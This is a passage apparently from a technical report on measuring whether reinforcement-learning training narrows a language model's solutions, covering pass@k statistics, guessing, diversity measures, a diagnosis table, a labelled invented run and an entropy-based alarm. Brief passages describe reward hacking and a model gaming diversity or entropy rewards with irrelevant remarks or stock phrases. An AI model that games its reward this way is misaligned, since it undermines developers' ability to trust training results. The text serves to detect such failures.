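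| Test set | Margin with $n=4k$ | Margin with $n=k$ |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (30 problems) | ±7.9 points | ±17.9 points |
| HumanEval (164) | ±3.4 | ±7.7 |
| MATH500 (500) | ±1.9 | ±4.4 |

The actual error is usually smaller, because the worst case assumes that every problem has the success rate that makes its estimate least certain.

These margins treat the test problems as fixed. An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs on this kind of problem in general must also allow for the uncertainty from the choice of problems. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, calculated intervals that include this uncertainty. With 30 problems and five attempts at each, the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Comparing two models on the same problems gives a more precise answer, because each problem's difficulty affects both models.

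Tironi and colleagues also estimate pass@$k$ for $k$ larger than the number of attempts they sampled, by fitting a smooth distribution to the success rates across problems. With ten attempts per problem, their estimate of the mean of pass@1 to pass@60 was off by 2.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 for the shortcut. They recommend the direct estimate once the number of attempts reaches $k$. Extrapolation is a poor way to look for lost coverage, because a success rate of 0.1% is hard to tell from zero with only ten attempts, so the upper end of the predicted curve depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

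Results also vary between repeated training runs. Zhou's three GRPO runs ended with pass@256 of 67.6%, 68.3% and 68.9%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The 95% interval for their mean is 66.7% to 69.9%, so an evaluator can't conclude from these figures that overall pass@256 fell. But the 39-point fall on boundary problems, which he measured on a separate set of 3,000 problems, has an interval of 31.5 to 46.5 points. On MATH500, an easy benchmark, average pass@256 in the same runs rose from 96.2% to 97.2%. An evaluator who checked only MATH500 or only the overall average would have missed the fall on boundary problems.

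### Guessing

When $k$ is very large, a model can get a high pass@k by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per question, the base model reached a pass@k of 100%. A program that picked one of those 30 values at random would reach 24% with eight attempts, 66% with 32 and over 99.9% with 256.

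*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32. That limit is too strict for many tasks. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 32 random guesses include the correct answer only 3% of the time, but 256 include it 23% of the time. A limit of 32 would also hide many losses of coverage that appear only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

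Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@$\tau$, which is the share of problems with a success rate of at least $\tau$. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

The weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ concentrates near $\tau = 0$ as $k$ grows, so pass@k at large $k$ depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds. On a harder version of the probability questions, the base model did well at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage dropped sharply at 2.5%.

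The threshold should be above the success rate expected from guessing, but a high threshold discards useful solutions. If each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, a system that can check its answers and makes 256 attempts will solve it 99% of the time, yet Cover@0.2 counts that problem as unsolved. Reading the rare solutions is slower but distinguishes sound reasoning from lucky guesses.

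### What each measure misses

Policy entropy can mislead an evaluator because it falls when a model becomes confident in good solutions, and Wang and colleagues found that it can stay high under template collapse. Input dependence can mislead too, because a model can score high on it just by copying out the question.

Raising the temperature increases entropy, but it may not bring back a lost solution. Suppose training has reduced the probability of the right opening token to one in a million, and a single wrong opening has nearly all the rest. A temperature of 1.5 raises the right opening to about one in 10,000, which gives only a 2.5% chance of seeing it in 256 attempts. It also makes errors more likely at every later token. Zhou made a similar prediction but didn't test it. In the closest experiment, by Yue and colleagues, matching the base model's entropy recovered only a little of the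 lost coverage.

Counts of distinct phrases can rise even as variety in meaning falls. When Karouzos and colleagues tested creative writing, variety in wording more than tripled while variety in meaning fell by more than half. Average pass@k can also stay level when a model starts solving 40 problems and stops solving 40 others, which matters if the lost ones are all in geometry.

A diversity measure becomes less trustworthy once it is part of the reward. A model rewarded for the distance between its solutions' embeddings could add a different irrelevant remark to each solution while using the same method for all of them. DRIFT, the image-generation method that rewards DreamSim distance, showed a milder version of this problem, since it had a clear lead only on that diversity measure. A model can similarly earn an entropy bonus by varying stock phrases. An evaluator should therefore use at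 least one diversity measure that was not used in training.

### Combining the measures

In this table, "up", "level" and "down" compare a checkpoint with the starting model. "Level" means the interval for the difference includes zero and is narrow enough to rule out a change that would matter.

| Training reward | Held-out accuracy | Pass@k at large k | Variety among correct outputs | Input dependence | Likely diagnosis | Next test |
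|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Level or up | Level or up | Level or up | Healthy improvement | Repeat with another training seed |
| Up | Up | Down | Any | Level | Rare solutions lost | List problems gained and lost, then test earlier checkpoints |
| Up | Up | Level or up | Down | Level | Fewer methods per problem | Try variants that need the missing methods |
| Up | Level or up | Level or up | Any | Down | Template collapse | Cut the reasoning short and see whether the answer changes |
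| Up | Level | Level | Level | Level | Memorised training problems | Compare accuracy on old and new problems from one source |
| Up | Down | Any | Any | Any | Reward hacking or severe overfitting | Re-mark accepted training outputs by hand |
| Level | Level | Level or down | Down | Any | Stalled learning | Count groups in which every rollout has the same reward |

A run can match more than one row, because a model may lose rare solutions and start writing generic reasoning at the same time. The table has no column for entropy because entropy can fall in any of these cases.

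Rising reward with falling accuracy is the most urgent combination, because further training makes the model worse at its task. Verma reports a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. He recommends checking each part of the reward first, then auditing the model's behaviour.

### An invented run

Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 600 steps. The evaluator samples 256 outputs for each of 500 held-out problems and runs the retrieval test on batches of 64 prompts:

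| Measure | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Policy entropy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Pass@1 | 28% | 41% | 44% | 45% |
| Pass@16 | 62% | 68% | 66% | 63% |
| Pass@128 | 80% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| Vendi score, four correct outputs per problem | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Retrieval accuracy | 90% | 89% | 90% | 88% |

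At step 600, reward and accuracy are up, pass@128 and variety among correct outputs are down, and input dependence is level. This matches the second row of the diagnosis table, so the next test is to list the problems gained and lost. The starting model solved 412 problems at least once in 256 attempts. The trained model lost 55 of these and gained 15 others, for a total of 372. The net loss is 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 11.

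Some of these changes are due to chance. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 256 yields no success in 37% of sets of 256 attempts, so it can appear lost even if the model hasn't changed. To measure this effect, the evaluator draws a second set of samples from the starting model and compares it with the first. The second set has no correct solution for 14 problems solved in the first, but has one for 12 problems that were unsolved. Chance could therefore explain about a quarter of the trained model's losses and most of its gains. The evaluator also reads the starting model's correct solutions to 30 of the lost problems and finds sound reasoning in 24, so guessing explains only a minority of those solutions.

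Earlier checkpoints show when the loss began. The checkpoint at step 200 has the same pass@128 as the starting model and most of the gain in accuracy. A developer whose users take one answer would still choose step 600, which is right 45% of the time instead of 41%. For a system that makes 128 attempts and checks them, step 200 is better by eight points. The developer could also resume from step 200 with one of the training methods that protect rare solutions. The lower Vendi score is a separate concern, and the evaluator would need to test the model on variants of the problems to find out whether the missing solution methods matter.

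Pass@16 gives a warning that takes less work to obtain. At step 600 it is one point above the starting model's, but it has fallen five points since step 200. Comparing each checkpoint only with the starting model would miss that decline.

### The plateau-based alarm

Automatic alarms could spare developers some of this work, but an alarm designed to detect stalled learning may not detect narrowing. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to research questions with web searches and images. They regard falling entropy as normal while the agent improves, so their alarm goes off only when entropy keeps falling and the outcome score has stopped changing. With $\bar H_u$ and $\bar a_u$ as moving averages of entropy and outcome score at update $u$, and $w$ as the length of the window, the conditions are

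$$\bar H_{u-w}-\bar H_u \ge \delta_H \quad\text{and}\quad |\bar a_u-\bar a_{u-w}| \le \delta_a$$

Both conditions must hold for several checks in a row. The trainer then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse, raises the entropy bonus and lowers the learning rate.

The resumed training reached a higher validation score than the original continuation. The evidence comes from a single resumed run, which changed the entropy bonus and the learning rate together. The agent scored 42.3% in final validation with up to 75 rounds of tool use, and 35.7% on the main benchmark test with up to 50. If earlier checkpoints were validated with a lower limit, part of the apparent gain came from the extra rounds.

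The second condition keeps the alarm off while the reward is rising by more than $\delta_a$ per window. In the invented run, the reward rises by 0.025 per 100 steps even in the last third of training. With a window of 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.01, the alarm stays off while pass@128 falls by eight points. The alarm would also have stayed off in the run by Yue and colleagues if the reward rose steadily, since accuracy on the training problems rose by about 5.5 points per 100 steps as coverage fell.

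The alarm may also fail once the reward levels off. In the models that Cui and colleagues trained, entropy and performance levelled off at about the same time. Suppose the invented run continues to step 800 with its reward fixed at 0.60 and its entropy at 0.15. The reward condition now holds, but entropy is no longer falling, so the alarm still doesn't go off. The alarm would also miss template collapse with stable entropy. The rule suits its original purpose of restarting an agent that has stopped learning too early. To detect narrowing, a developer could check whether held-out pass@k has fallen below its best earlier value, regardless of the reward.

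### Checks during training and in a full evaluation

Some of these checks cost almost nothing because they use text that the trainer has already generated. The figures below are rough and count outputs, since the cost of each output depends on its length and the size of the model:

| Check | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, entropy, response length, share of groups with identical rewards | Every step | No new outputs |
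| Retrieval test on eight prompts with 16 rollouts each | Every 10 to 50 steps | 1,024 probability calculations on existing text |
| Pass@1 to pass@16 on 200 held-out problems | Every checkpoint | 6,400 outputs, at 32 per problem |
| Pass@1 to pass@128 on 500 held-out problems | Full evaluation | 128,000 outputs per model |
| Variety among four correct outputs on each of 200 problems | Full evaluation | 1,200 judgements of pairs per model |
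| Reading accepted outputs and rare successes | Full evaluation | 50 to 100 outputs per model |
| Another training seed | Before a general claim about the method | The cost of the whole run |

Each of Zhou's runs generated about two million rollouts (1,000 updates with 2,048 rollouts each). Sampling 128,000 outputs from one checkpoint adds about 6% to that number. Doing this for the starting model and three checkpoints adds 25%, although the evaluator can reuse the starting model's samples for later runs.

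An evaluator who only needs to know which problems a model can solve within 256 attempts can stop sampling each problem at its first success. A problem with a 50% success rate then takes two attempts on average, one with a 1% rate takes 92, and one the model never solves takes all 256. This greatly reduces the number of attempts when most problems are easy. But the evaluator records only which attempt first succeeded, so the estimator above no longer applies, and there are too few correct outputs to measure variety.

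Agents that use tools take much longer to test. Tai and colleagues needed an average of 25.3 minutes to generate 512 attempts during most of their training. At that rate, 256 attempts at each of 500 problems would take more than four days per model, while 32 attempts at each of 100 problems would take under three hours. The smaller evaluation is enough for a rough estimate of pass@16. But a solution that the model finds once in 200 attempts would appear in only 15% of sets of 32 attempts, so an evaluator usually wouldn't notice if the model stopped finding it.
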